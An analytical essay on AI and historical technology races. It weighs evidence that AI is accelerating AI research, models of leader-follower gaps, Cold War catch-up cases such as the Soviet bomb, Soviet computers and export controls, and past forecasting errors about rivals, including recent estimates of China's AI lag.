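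Results from public tests were less clear. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can raise the pace without AI doing any of the research. By August, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. Part of the disagreement may be about which models to count. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

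METR's finding concerns one leader's speed and does not measure how fast any follower is moving. In the simple model, doubling the leader's speed produces a much larger capability gap but adds less than one month of lag, as the table above shows. Anthropic seems to take diffusion seriously. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

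### What could keep the lead from growing

Research may get harder faster than AI makes it easier, and this affects how many model generations a six-month lead represents. Suppose the first generation takes 6 months and each generation makes research 1.5 times as productive. If each new generation requires 1.2 times as much research as the last, the next two take 4.8 and 3.8 months. By the time the leader finishes its tenth generation, a six-month lead has grown from one generation to about five. If each new generation instead requires twice as much research as the last, the next two take 8 and 10.7 months, and by the fourth, a six-month lead has shrunk to less than half a generation.

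Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how steep the returns are at Anthropic. Overall progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. Since compute was not growing faster, doubling the overall pace meant improving algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers have already used many of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

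Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, finds the result alarming because further gains could compound quickly. But the same arithmetic helps a follower. If ten times the labour only doubles overall progress, a rival with half as much AI labour as the leader and equal computing power for experiments would improve its algorithms at about 70% of the leader's speed.

It is still unclear whether the loop will speed up or run down. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR's report made Davidson much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). The doubling rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments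 makes extra labour nearly useless. A shortage could still limit progress later, and Davidson concludes that it "still could go either way". IFP allows for an even weaker effect, in which full automation only maintains the present rate of progress.

Unlike ordinary diffusion, theft can close the gap in one step. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by copying models or stealing algorithmic secrets. Suppose the invented follower steals the leader's newest model and catches up. If it learns nothing else from the theft, the leader will be 15 points ahead again after about five months. But a stolen model that can do AI research also speeds up the thief's own research, if the thief has enough chips to run many copies. A country short of chips would gain less and might have to steal again.

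Even without theft, the follower may automate its own research soon after the leader does. Gan assumes that a given level of capability makes research equally productive in both countries, so the follower gets the same boost when it reaches that level, although with less compute it uses the boost more slowly. If AI research eventually reaches a limit, the follower can close much of the gap while the leader is stalled.

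Self-improvement alone, then, doesn't guarantee a permanent lead unless it gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage. Gan's model doesn't show whether it would. In most calculations of catastrophe risk, Gan assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's programme, for example by intervening against it. Gan acknowledges this assumption and also runs the model without it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning a race would bring complete domination, and they note that without it the losers may eventually catch up.

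### What rivals know about each other

Gan's follower pursues a fixed research programme whatever it believes about the leader, whereas real governments react to what they know or think they know. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager modelled countries that choose how safely to develop a dangerous technology, varying what the countries know about national capabilities. Gan summarises their central question as how the risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive the race is.

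A simple hypothetical game shows why information could matter. The leader is ahead by either one month or six, with equal probability. Either side can cut corners on safety to save three months. Winning is worth 100, and the risk of accidents lowers the expected payoff of any side that cuts corners by 60.

Revealing the gap makes this race more dangerous on average. If both sides know that the gap is six months, neither cuts corners, because saving three months cannot change who wins. If both know that the gap is one month, the follower can win by cutting corners unless the leader does the same. In equilibrium both randomize, with the follower cutting corners 60% of the time and the leader 40%. If neither knows the gap, cutting corners can change the result only half the time. The expected gain is then at most 50, which is less than the 60 lost by cutting corners, so both stay careful.

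If the cost of cutting corners is lowered to 40, the effect reverses, and publishing the gap halves the average amount of corner-cutting. Two rivals that don't know the gap now take risks even when it is six months and the risks are pointless, while informed rivals still take them only when the race is close. Raising the value of winning would have the same effect as lowering the cost, so better information might reduce corner-cutting in a race for a decisive prize but increase it in a race for a smaller one.

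In AI, both sides would have to guess, because companies' strongest models are often unreleased and outsiders can disagree with a developer even after looking inside the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

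## Past technology races and how long rivals took

Modeling a technology race requires an estimate of how long a rival will take to catch up, and past races are one of the few sources for one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom collected six such races in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what could happen once AI surpasses human intelligence.

### Six Cold War races

Bostrom wanted to know whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He picked technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered important, for military or symbolic reasons, and listed the year each country first had them. The lags are his own estimates, which he describes as very approximate. His table also covers other countries, including China.

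| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Lag between the two | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission (atomic) bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 months | 1964 |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | 1952 | 1953 or 1955 | 36 months | 1967 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 months | 1970 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 month | 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile in service | 1959 | 1960 | 4 months | 1971 |
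| Several warheads on one missile, each with its own target | 1970 | 1975 | 60 months | 2007 |

Bostrom concluded that rivals in past technology races typically trailed the leader by a few months to a few years. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, the first project to make that transition would therefore almost certainly finish it before the second began. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

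The rival caught up within four months in three of the six races and took three years or more in the other three, so none of the lags was close to the average of about 26 months. The three short lags all involved rockets, which both countries had been developing for years.

The lags also depend on what counts as having the technology. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got some of its energy from fusion, and in 1955 it tested one that got most of its energy that way. Bostrom measures the lag to the second test, which gives 36 months. Measuring to the first would give about a year.

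Bostrom measured the lag of the nearest follower, which in all six races was one of the two superpowers. Other countries took much longer. China reached the same six milestones 12 to 42 years after the first country, with a median of 17 years. Some of that delay reflects poverty or a lack of interest rather than inability, since China in 1961 had more urgent needs to fund than human spaceflight. But a planner who takes "a few months to a few years" from this table is assuming that the rival resembles the Soviet Union of the 1950s.

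### How the Soviet Union got the atomic bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. Spying is the best-known part of how the Soviets caught up. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British bomb team who also worked at Los Alamos, gave them key information on implosion, a method of detonating a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of a book by the historian David Holloway.

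Holloway also stresses how good Soviet physics already was. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he says that two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated by 1941 that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of nuclear material. Scientists in Britain had recently found, similarly, that kilograms would be enough, rather than tons, which led the British government to start a bomb project. Holloway thinks the Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without intelligence from spies, though more slowly.

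For years, Soviet leaders made little use of what their spies sent. The British report on the bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, but the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap, and the German army was approaching the city. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942. Holloway calculates that it still had no more than about a thousand people in early 1945. Stalin turned it into a crash programme only after Hiroshima, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people.

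About half of the people working on the Soviet project were mining uranium or looking for it. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from, and in December General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, claimed that the United States controlled 90% of the world's supply of uranium and thorium. The next year, Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the part of Germany they occupied. Soviet scientists had also found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, though it may not have saved a year on the bomb itself. German scientists also helped, especially with enriching uranium. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) concludes that German help sped up the Soviet bomb but was not necessary.

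In October 1941 President Roosevelt told his advisers to explore building an atomic bomb, and the first test came three years and nine months later. The Soviet crash programme took four years. The Soviets had good spies, captured uranium and proof that a bomb was possible, but their country had just lost 26 or 27 million people, and they were no faster than the Americans. Most of the 49-month lag between the two countries' first tests came from the Soviets' late start. A government that judges its rival's ability by such a lag may be badly surprised once the rival makes the project its first priority.

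### Hydrogen bombs and missiles

The lag was shorter for the hydrogen bomb, probably because the Soviet Union now had its own reactors, weapons laboratories and experienced designers. Espionage may have helped less this time, and even done some harm, because early reports from the United States described designs that turned out not to work.

In long-range missiles, neither country was clearly the follower, because the order depends on the milestone. The Soviet Union used a modified intercontinental missile to launch the first satellite, four months before the United States launched one. But by Bostrom's dates, the United States put intercontinental missiles into service four months before the Soviet Union did.

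### Copying IBM

Soviet computing never caught up, although it had excellent mathematicians, a large spy service and the world's most successful designs to copy. From 1969 the Soviet Union and its East European allies developed the Ryad computers, modelled on IBM's System/360 and later its System/370. According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), both generations of Ryad arrived seven to eight years after the IBM machines they imitated. The agency put Soviet microprocessors four to six years behind American ones and high-performance magnetic disks about ten years behind. Those figures compare dates of first delivery. After allowing for quantity, quality and performance for the money, the CIA added about four years to the lag in large computers.

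This steady following left Soviet computer users very far behind. If computers double in speed every two years, for instance, a machine seven years out of date is about one-eleventh as fast as the newest one.

Copying IBM's computers removed many of the risks of designing a new one and sometimes saved labour and time, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980). But a copier has to wait for something to copy, so it narrows the gap only if it copies faster than the inventor invents. Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. Soviet components ran at different speeds from IBM's, which made the lowest level of IBM's code practically useless, and young programmers found translating the rest tedious. They also could not learn from documents how to test a large software system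 and make its parts work together.

Western technical literature could also mislead the Soviets. They used twelve-layer circuit boards in the ES-1050, one of their faster machines, probably because that literature had praised boards with many layers. American designers typically used no more than four layers for such circuits. They had lost enthusiasm for adding more because each layer meant more defective boards, and the Soviet designers may not have heard about this. Some of the machines barely worked for long periods after installation.

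After the Soviet bloc chose IBM's designs, it had to stay compatible with them or lose its investment in software and training. In 1980 the CIA expected this commitment to increase the bloc's lag.

Scale also mattered. The historian Chris Miller, in an interview published by Big Think, points out that American chipmakers had a vast civilian market, which paid for more research. Companies outside the Communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Small producers also learn more slowly, because making millions of chips soon reveals which steps ruin them.

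Even so, copying alone does not explain the result. Several Western companies built successful computers on IBM's design. East Germany did better than the Soviet Union within the same programme, and its ES-1040 could run an unmodified IBM operating system. Soviet managers had little reason to try anything new, because installing new technology could make them miss a quota. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites a 1975 survey that found 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand with tracing paper, years after Xerox had sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers.

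### What export controls added

Western countries meanwhile tried to preserve the gap. From 1949 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body that agreed on lists of technology, including computers and machine tools, to withhold from the Soviet bloc. It lasted until 1994.

Commentators still disagree about how much CoCom achieved. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, argues that the controls were critical to the Western victory, but that they worked much better because the Communist economies had chosen to trade little with the West. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, think the Soviet Union held itself back more than CoCom did. By the early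 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were stealing foreign technology, and the Soviet Union got much of what it wanted but could not use it well.

Estimates from the time are hard to reconcile. The official who ran the Pentagon's export control effort said in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Yet in 1986 the CIA put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind and, as Merton reports, called export controls only "possibly" a factor. The estimates may differ partly because they measured different things. The CIA's 1985 figures put the Soviet lag in memory chips and microprocessors at three to six years, based on first deliveries, and the agency thought counting quantity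 and quality would add several more.

Export controls probably mattered most where the Soviets lacked one tool, such as the accurate milling machines they needed to make quiet submarine propellers. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the CoCom export rules and sold them such machines, and Soviet submarines became much harder to track. A similar purchase could not have fixed the Soviet computer industry, which was short of good components, experienced programmers and demanding customers.

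### Chinese engines and Chinese batteries

China has caught up with its rivals in some technologies but not others. Its fighter engines were still behind American ones in early 2019, despite heavy spending. But Chinese companies now supply 80% of the world's lithium-ion batteries and 80% of solar cell exports, according to Lind and Mastanduno. They also count China as a dominant player in high-speed rail. Market shares measure sales rather than technical quality, but companies rarely win 80% of a market with products far behind the best.

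The Chinese government backed fighter engines, batteries and solar cells in roughly the same decades, so neither China's general level of skill nor its determination can explain the difference in results. Access to foreign expertise and money is a more likely explanation. China made foreign companies hand over technology as a condition of investing there, and its solar industry drew on Australian researchers and Californian venture capital. No Western engine maker could teach China to build the best fighter engines on those terms. Batteries and solar cells also have enormous civilian markets, which gave Chinese factories the practice that Soviet chipmakers never got. A company learns much less from making a few hundred engines for one air force.

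### Thresholds and moving frontiers

The Soviet bomb and the Soviet computer also differ in that the bomb had to reach a *fixed threshold*, a level of ability that does not change, while the computer had to match a *moving frontier*, whatever the leader can do at the moment. Suppose the leader is at 100 points and gains five a month, while the follower is at 70 and gains three. After ten months, the follower reaches 100 and the leader is at 150. If the follower needed 100 points for some purpose, it has succeeded. If it needed to match the leader, it has fallen further behind, because the gap has grown from 30 points to 50.

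The table compares five cases. The entries on know-how are rough judgements.

| Case | Goal | Unwritten know-how | Follower's resources | Access to the leader's supply chain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Threshold | Considerable, but the physicists were strong | Enormous after 1945 | Hardly any, but substitutes in Eastern Europe | Success after four years |
| Soviet long-range missiles | Threshold | Considerable, gained over years of its own work | Very large | Hardly needed | Success within months |
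| Soviet mainframe computers | Moving frontier | High | Large but badly used | Restricted, with many leaks | Steady lag of 7–8 years |
| Chinese fighter engines | Moving frontier | Very high | Large | Restricted | Still behind in 2019 |
| Chinese batteries and solar cells | Moving frontier | Lower, and foreigners taught some of it | Large, with a huge home market | Open | Market leadership |

The Soviet Union reached both thresholds, but only one of the three attempts to catch up with a moving frontier succeeded. That effort had open access to foreign technology and relatively little to learn by trial and error. Funding explains less of the difference in outcomes, because all five efforts had plenty. With only five cases, nobody can tell which of the other differences mattered most.

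A follower can also pass a threshold, such as having missiles that can reach their targets, with technology well behind the frontier. The Soviet Union was years behind the United States in chips. Its electronics were less reliable, so its engineers put three computers on each intercontinental missile where the Americans used one. Individual computers failed in flight tests, but by 1985 the CIA knew of no test failure that it could blame on the three computers as a group.

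Rivals don't always catch up. The Soviet Union tried to land people on the Moon but gave up some years after the Americans succeeded. A country that wants the prestige of being first has little reason to continue once it has lost, but a second country to get nuclear weapons still gains most of the protection they offer.

### Why these races are a poor sample

In all six races in Bostrom's table, the second superpower had the technology within about five years of the first. He chose races that people remember as races, and such a list can easily leave out followers that failed. His table omits the crewed Moon landing, for example, which the Soviet Union never achieved. It also leaves out technologies that spread without anyone caring who came first. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* suggests that Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race, but he got rich without changing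 the balance of power, and every developed country now has electricity.

The six races are not independent either. All were between the same two countries, and the three short lags came from closely related rockets, so the six races are closer to two or three pieces of evidence than to six.

Bostrom suspected that AI might have more in common with mathematical discoveries, which need no new factories. British government cryptographers secretly knew two of the central ideas of modern encryption by the early 1970s, and academics found them independently in 1976 and 1978. The academics caught up within a few years without knowing they were behind. Large software projects might be an even better comparison, but companies release software in small steps, so there is seldom a clear date from which to measure a lag.

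AI competition involves both fixed thresholds and a moving frontier. Designing a particular weapon or automating a particular job takes a certain level of ability, and a follower that keeps improving will probably reach that level whatever the leader does. Overall quality is a moving frontier, and so are some abilities that look like thresholds. For example, a model that can break into today's banking software may be unable to do so in two years if banks have used better models to fix the software.

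AI that can do AI research might also speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, whereas having an atomic bomb did not help a country design the next one much faster. Bostrom gives an example in which AI takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence. It spends the first nine months reaching the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and the last three going from there to superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start would finish three months before the follower reached the nine-month mark. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, even though three of the six lags in his table were longer than six months and none of them gave either superpower permanent control.

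## Forecasts of a rival's progress and how they turned out

Bostrom could list the lags in his six races because the races were over, but governments have to plan before they know the lag. In 1945, American officials wanted to know how long the United States would be the only country with atomic bombs, and many people predicted a date. Those predictions can be checked against the Soviet test of August 1949.

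### The first Soviet bomb

Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that General Groves gave three different estimates in the autumn of 1945 of how long another country would need to build an atomic bomb. In September he told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that a great power would need five to twenty years, depending on its effort. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need fifteen to twenty years, and more likely twenty, if they worked in complete secrecy. The day before his November statement, at a hearing of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), he had said that he could repeat the American project from nothing in about two years if nobody interfered.

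Many of the project's scientists expected a Soviet bomb much sooner. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, cites a committee under the physicist James Franck, which estimated in June 1945 that the Soviets would need three or four years. The chemist Irving Langmuir estimated three. But Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", a forecast he later called "a bad guess".

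The official estimates came mainly from the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the CIA's analytical office until 1950. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 ORE expected a Soviet bomb "at some time between 1950 and 1953", and that its analysts then moved towards the later date, making their estimates more precise but less accurate. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memo to President Truman, gave mid-1950 as "the earliest date by which it is remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date.

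| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Predicted date of the bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Franck committee | Mid-1948 to mid-1949 | 2 to 14 months too early |
| November 1945 | Langmuir | Late 1948 | About 9 months too early |
| November 1945 | Groves | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | About 1951 | About 2 years too late |
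| October 1946 | ORE | 1950 to 1953 | 4 months to 4 years too late |
| December 1947 | ORE | Not before 1951, and probably not before 1953 | At least 16 months too late |
| July 1948 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953 | Almost 4 years too late |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 | About 16 months too late |

The CIA repeated its 1953 forecast for the first Soviet atomic bomb on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested one. It repeated the forecast on 20 September, three weeks after the test, although by then most of the American experts studying the fallout were convinced that a bomb had gone off.

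### Why the bomb came early

ORE had very little direct evidence, so its analysts used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, a stage the United States had reached in December 1942. The first American test came 31 months later. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit".

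The Soviets beat this limit by four months. They started their first reactor in December 1946 and held their test 32 months later. The analysts' worst case was almost exactly right about the time from first reactor to test, but wrong by about half a year about when the reactor would start. For their most probable date, however, the analysts assumed that the Soviets would be much slower than the Americans.

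That assumption rested mainly on the American hold on the world's known uranium. The extent of that hold was highly secret, which may explain why people with more access to secrets tended to predict later dates, as Gordin points out. But nobody had looked very hard for uranium before the war, and it turned out to be fairly common. The Soviets could also use much poorer ore than Groves thought practical.

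ORE had evidence that its uranium figures were too low. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, East Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. The only known use for that much pure calcium was extracting uranium metal from its ore, and 30 tons a month was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. Wartime aerial photographs supported the source's account. ORE's analysts took the calcium as evidence of two large reactors, but concluded that the Soviets did not have enough uranium to run them, because they trusted pre-war geological surveys more than the shipping records.

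Groves also based his long estimate on the views of the companies that had built the American plants, which he consulted in mid-1945. A vice president of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a gas diffusion plant for separating uranium, unless they obtained American knowledge. The president of DuPont thought they would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant, even with the basic plans. Knowing the difficulties they had overcome probably made it harder for these men to imagine anyone else succeeding. But the Soviets needed only one of the routes to work, and they used plutonium for their first bomb. Groves would have done better to base his estimate on the fastest route than on the difficulty of the whole American programme.

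The scientists whose forecasts came closest also made mistakes. In Gordin's view, many physicists gave too much weight to the physics and too little to the industrial problems, which did slow the Soviets down. Groves understood those problems but didn't foresee how much of a ruined country's wealth and labour Stalin would devote to solving them. In September 1945, 300 scientists at Los Alamos warned against using the American schedule as a guide, because everyone now knew that a bomb would work. ORE should have taken that argument more seriously.

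Gordin also blames vague questions. A forecaster who said "five years" might have meant five years to a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. People also said "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949, so the predicted date kept getting later. Their apparent agreement made the number look more reliable than it was.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the 1950s American analysts made the opposite mistake. From 1955 to 1957 they projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, and politicians warned of a "bomber gap". According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the Soviets never had more than 150, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers. Analysts had corrected the figures by 1958, after American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet aircraft factories.

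By then a "missile gap" had replaced it. From 1954 to early 1957, American analysts expected the first Soviet intercontinental missiles to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was nearly right. Then, in the second half of 1957, the Soviets tested such a missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In December, analysts wrote that the Soviets could have up to 500 missiles in place by mid-1961, but they had only four by then.

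Estimates of the number of Soviet missile launchers came down slowly. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a February 1960 forecast of 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 was still largely unchanged at the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much more of the Soviet Union, the agency reported 10 to 25, which was still too high.

This time analysts misjudged what the Soviets would choose to do, rather than what they could do, as had happened with the bomb. American radar had tracked the test flights, so the CIA knew that the missile worked, and its analysts assumed that Soviet leaders would want many of them quickly. But the Soviets had apparently decided in 1958 to build only a few of these clumsy first models and wait for a better one.

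Hardly any evidence could have corrected the mistake before the satellites did. Because the United States could not watch most of Soviet territory, analysts decided that not finding missile sites did not mean there were none. That was reasonable, but it left nothing to stop their estimates from rising. When the Soviets paused their missile tests for a long time in 1958–59, the CIA, Army and Navy thought the missile had problems, while the Air Force thought testing was finished and deployment had already begun.

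The services' estimates also tended to match their interests. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Army and Navy had expected the Soviets to have 50 missiles in mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile force, since it ran America's own bombers and land-based long-range missiles. Gordin describes the same split over the atomic bomb. The Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, expected the Soviets to have one soon, while the Navy, which perhaps feared becoming obsolete, expected it to take them longer. The evidence was thin enough that each service could have reached its estimate honestly.

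Garthoff adds that analysts deliberately leaned towards the worst plausible case. They thought an underestimate could end in defeat, while an overestimate would only leave the country overprepared. This reasoning treats the rival's plans as fixed. If the United States builds more missiles because it expects the Soviets to have 500, the Soviets may build more in response, so the forecast can help create the threat.

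### Wohlstetter's count

Many critics of defence spending concluded from the missile gap that the United States always exaggerates its rival's strength. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested this claim against 51 forecasts from the annual statements of American defence secretaries. Each forecast gave a high and a low figure for the number of missiles or bombers the Soviets would have some years later. He compared these figures with what the United States later believed the Soviets had deployed.

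| Weapon | Number of forecasts | Middle of the forecast range, as a share of the actual number | High figures that exceeded the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 67% | 2 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 74% | 3 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | 2 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | 2 |

The middle of the range was too high in only two of the 51 cases. Even these figures make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because many of the weapons already existed or were under construction when the forecasters wrote. Excluding those weapons, the Soviets added about three times as many intercontinental missiles as the middle forecast, and twice as many submarine-launched ones. The forecasts did not improve as American intelligence got better.

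Wohlstetter thought that public embarrassment over the missile gap had led officials to overcorrect and underestimate Soviet forces. Officials also believed that the Soviets needed only enough missiles to destroy some American cities. In 1964–65 the Soviet Union had about 200 intercontinental missiles, roughly the number that some American theorists considered sufficient. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in April 1965 that there was "no indication" that the Soviets wanted a force as large as America's. By October 1967 they had 720 launchers, up from 340 a year earlier. His department predicted that they would slow down, but they did not.

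The 51 forecasts provide much less evidence than 51 separate tests would, because officials repeated them year after year about the same build-up. A single wrong belief about Soviet aims could have produced most of the errors. The study refutes the claim that Americans always overestimate, but it can't show that they usually underestimate, which Wohlstetter did not claim. He thought officials err in both directions and sometimes get it right.

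Wohlstetter's best-known critic, the former defence official Paul C. Warnke, argued in 1975 that the two countries were like "apes on a treadmill" and that a lead in nuclear weapons was not worth having. He did not dispute Wohlstetter's figures, and he did not challenge his scholarship, according to *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), an account by his grandson Paul S. Warnke.

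In the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), the grandson accuses Wohlstetter of cherry-picking because he left out American officials' regular overestimates, in the same period, of Soviet missile accuracy and of Soviet progress in putting several warheads on one missile. Gregory Jones, who prepared many of Wohlstetter's figures, defends the articles as an attempt to base policy on facts. Both may have a point, since officials could undercount missiles while overrating their quality. Wohlstetter himself noted a similar mix of errors in the missile-gap forecasts. American forecasts for 1963 had too many missiles that could reach the United States and too few aimed at Europe, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

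### Mirror-imaging

Intelligence analysts use the term *mirror-imaging* for the assumption that a rival thinks and acts as one's own side would. It can lead them to overestimate or underestimate a rival. ORE based its timetable for the Soviet bomb on the American project and expected the bomb too late. After Sputnik, analysts assumed that the Soviets saw as much value in intercontinental missiles as Washington did, and expected too many. In the 1960s, officials assumed that the Soviets shared an American theory of how many missiles were enough, and expected too few.

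A planner therefore can't correct for mirror-imaging by always adding or subtracting a few years. Direct observation worked better. Photographs of factories ended the belief in a bomber gap, and photographs of launch sites ended the belief in a missile gap. But photographs show only what a rival has built so far. The officials Wohlstetter studied had good photographs and still made wrong forecasts, because they had to guess what would come next.

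### Forecasts about China's AI

Public forecasts have also both overestimated and underestimated China's progress in AI. The table compares four prominent forecasts with what happened. The last three speakers were describing the gap at the time, so the test of their claims is how soon a Chinese developer matched the best American models of that date.

| Date | Speaker | Judgement | What followed |
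|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company | China would catch up by 2020 and be ahead by 2025 | American models still led in 2025 |
| June 2023 | Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, in Foreign Affairs | Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind | A Chinese model had passed GPT-4, the best American model of June 2023, within 18 months |
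| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba | China was about two years behind | A Chinese model matched the leading American models of that spring within about eight months |
| May 2024 | Schmidt | The United States was two or three years ahead | The same model matched them within about seven months, and Schmidt had already changed his mind in November |

The Chinese model in the last three rows is DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on mathematics and programming as o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier.

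Schmidt's dates in 2017 closely followed those in the Chinese government's AI development plan of that year, which aimed to keep pace with the world's best by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead by 2030. A rival's published goals show what it wants but are a poor forecast of what it will achieve. A rival may also exaggerate what it already has, as the Soviet leader Khrushchev did during the missile gap when he encouraged Americans to believe in missiles he did not have.

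The estimates of 2023 and 2024 may have been less wrong than they look. Toner, Xiao and Ding were describing something close to the calendar lag, and Chinese models in mid-2023 may have been at a level that American models had reached two years earlier. It would be a mistake to read that lag as the time China needed to reach GPT-4. Four well-known statements are far too few to show a general bias, but they resemble the swing that Wohlstetter described, from too much fear of the rival to too little. The release of ChatGPT and the American chip controls, both in late 2022, may have encouraged that swing.

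Later estimates mostly put the gap at a few months. In June 2025 David Sacks said China was three to six months behind. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only "months" behind, but that Chinese companies had not yet shown they could push beyond the frontier.

Each of these people has a stake. Sacks wanted to sell older chips to China, and a small gap suggests that withholding them had achieved little. Hassabis competes with Chinese developers, and his doubt about their originality favours companies like his own. In 2024 Tsai's company was losing access to American chips, which he blamed for part of China's lag. Schmidt has invested in AI companies and has long urged Washington to spend more on AI. They may still be right, but a planner should not treat their agreement as several independent measurements.

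Gordin sees two of the old problems, secrecy and vague definitions, in AI forecasting, though the secrecy is now corporate rather than military. In the 1940s the follower's work was better hidden than the leader's, whereas today unreleased American models may lead outsiders to underestimate the American lead. An estimate of "three to six months" is hard to score when the speaker doesn't say which models it refers to or what they have to do. The Institute for Progress's forecast is much easier to check because it gives a date for Huawei's first chip to match the H200.

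### What Chinese developers and planners expect

Chinese developers have been more cautious than many Americans in predicting that Chinese companies will overtake American ones. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was a 20% chance or less that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. He explained that American companies could devote large amounts of compute to next-generation research, while his own team used most of its compute to serve customers. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, suggested at the same event that the gap might be widening.

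Lin and Tang had reason to sound modest, since a developer that wants more chips gains nothing by saying it can win without them. But they also knew their own laboratories, while the Americans were guessing from outside. Their pessimism could still fit a lag of months, because a company can follow closely for years without ever taking the lead.

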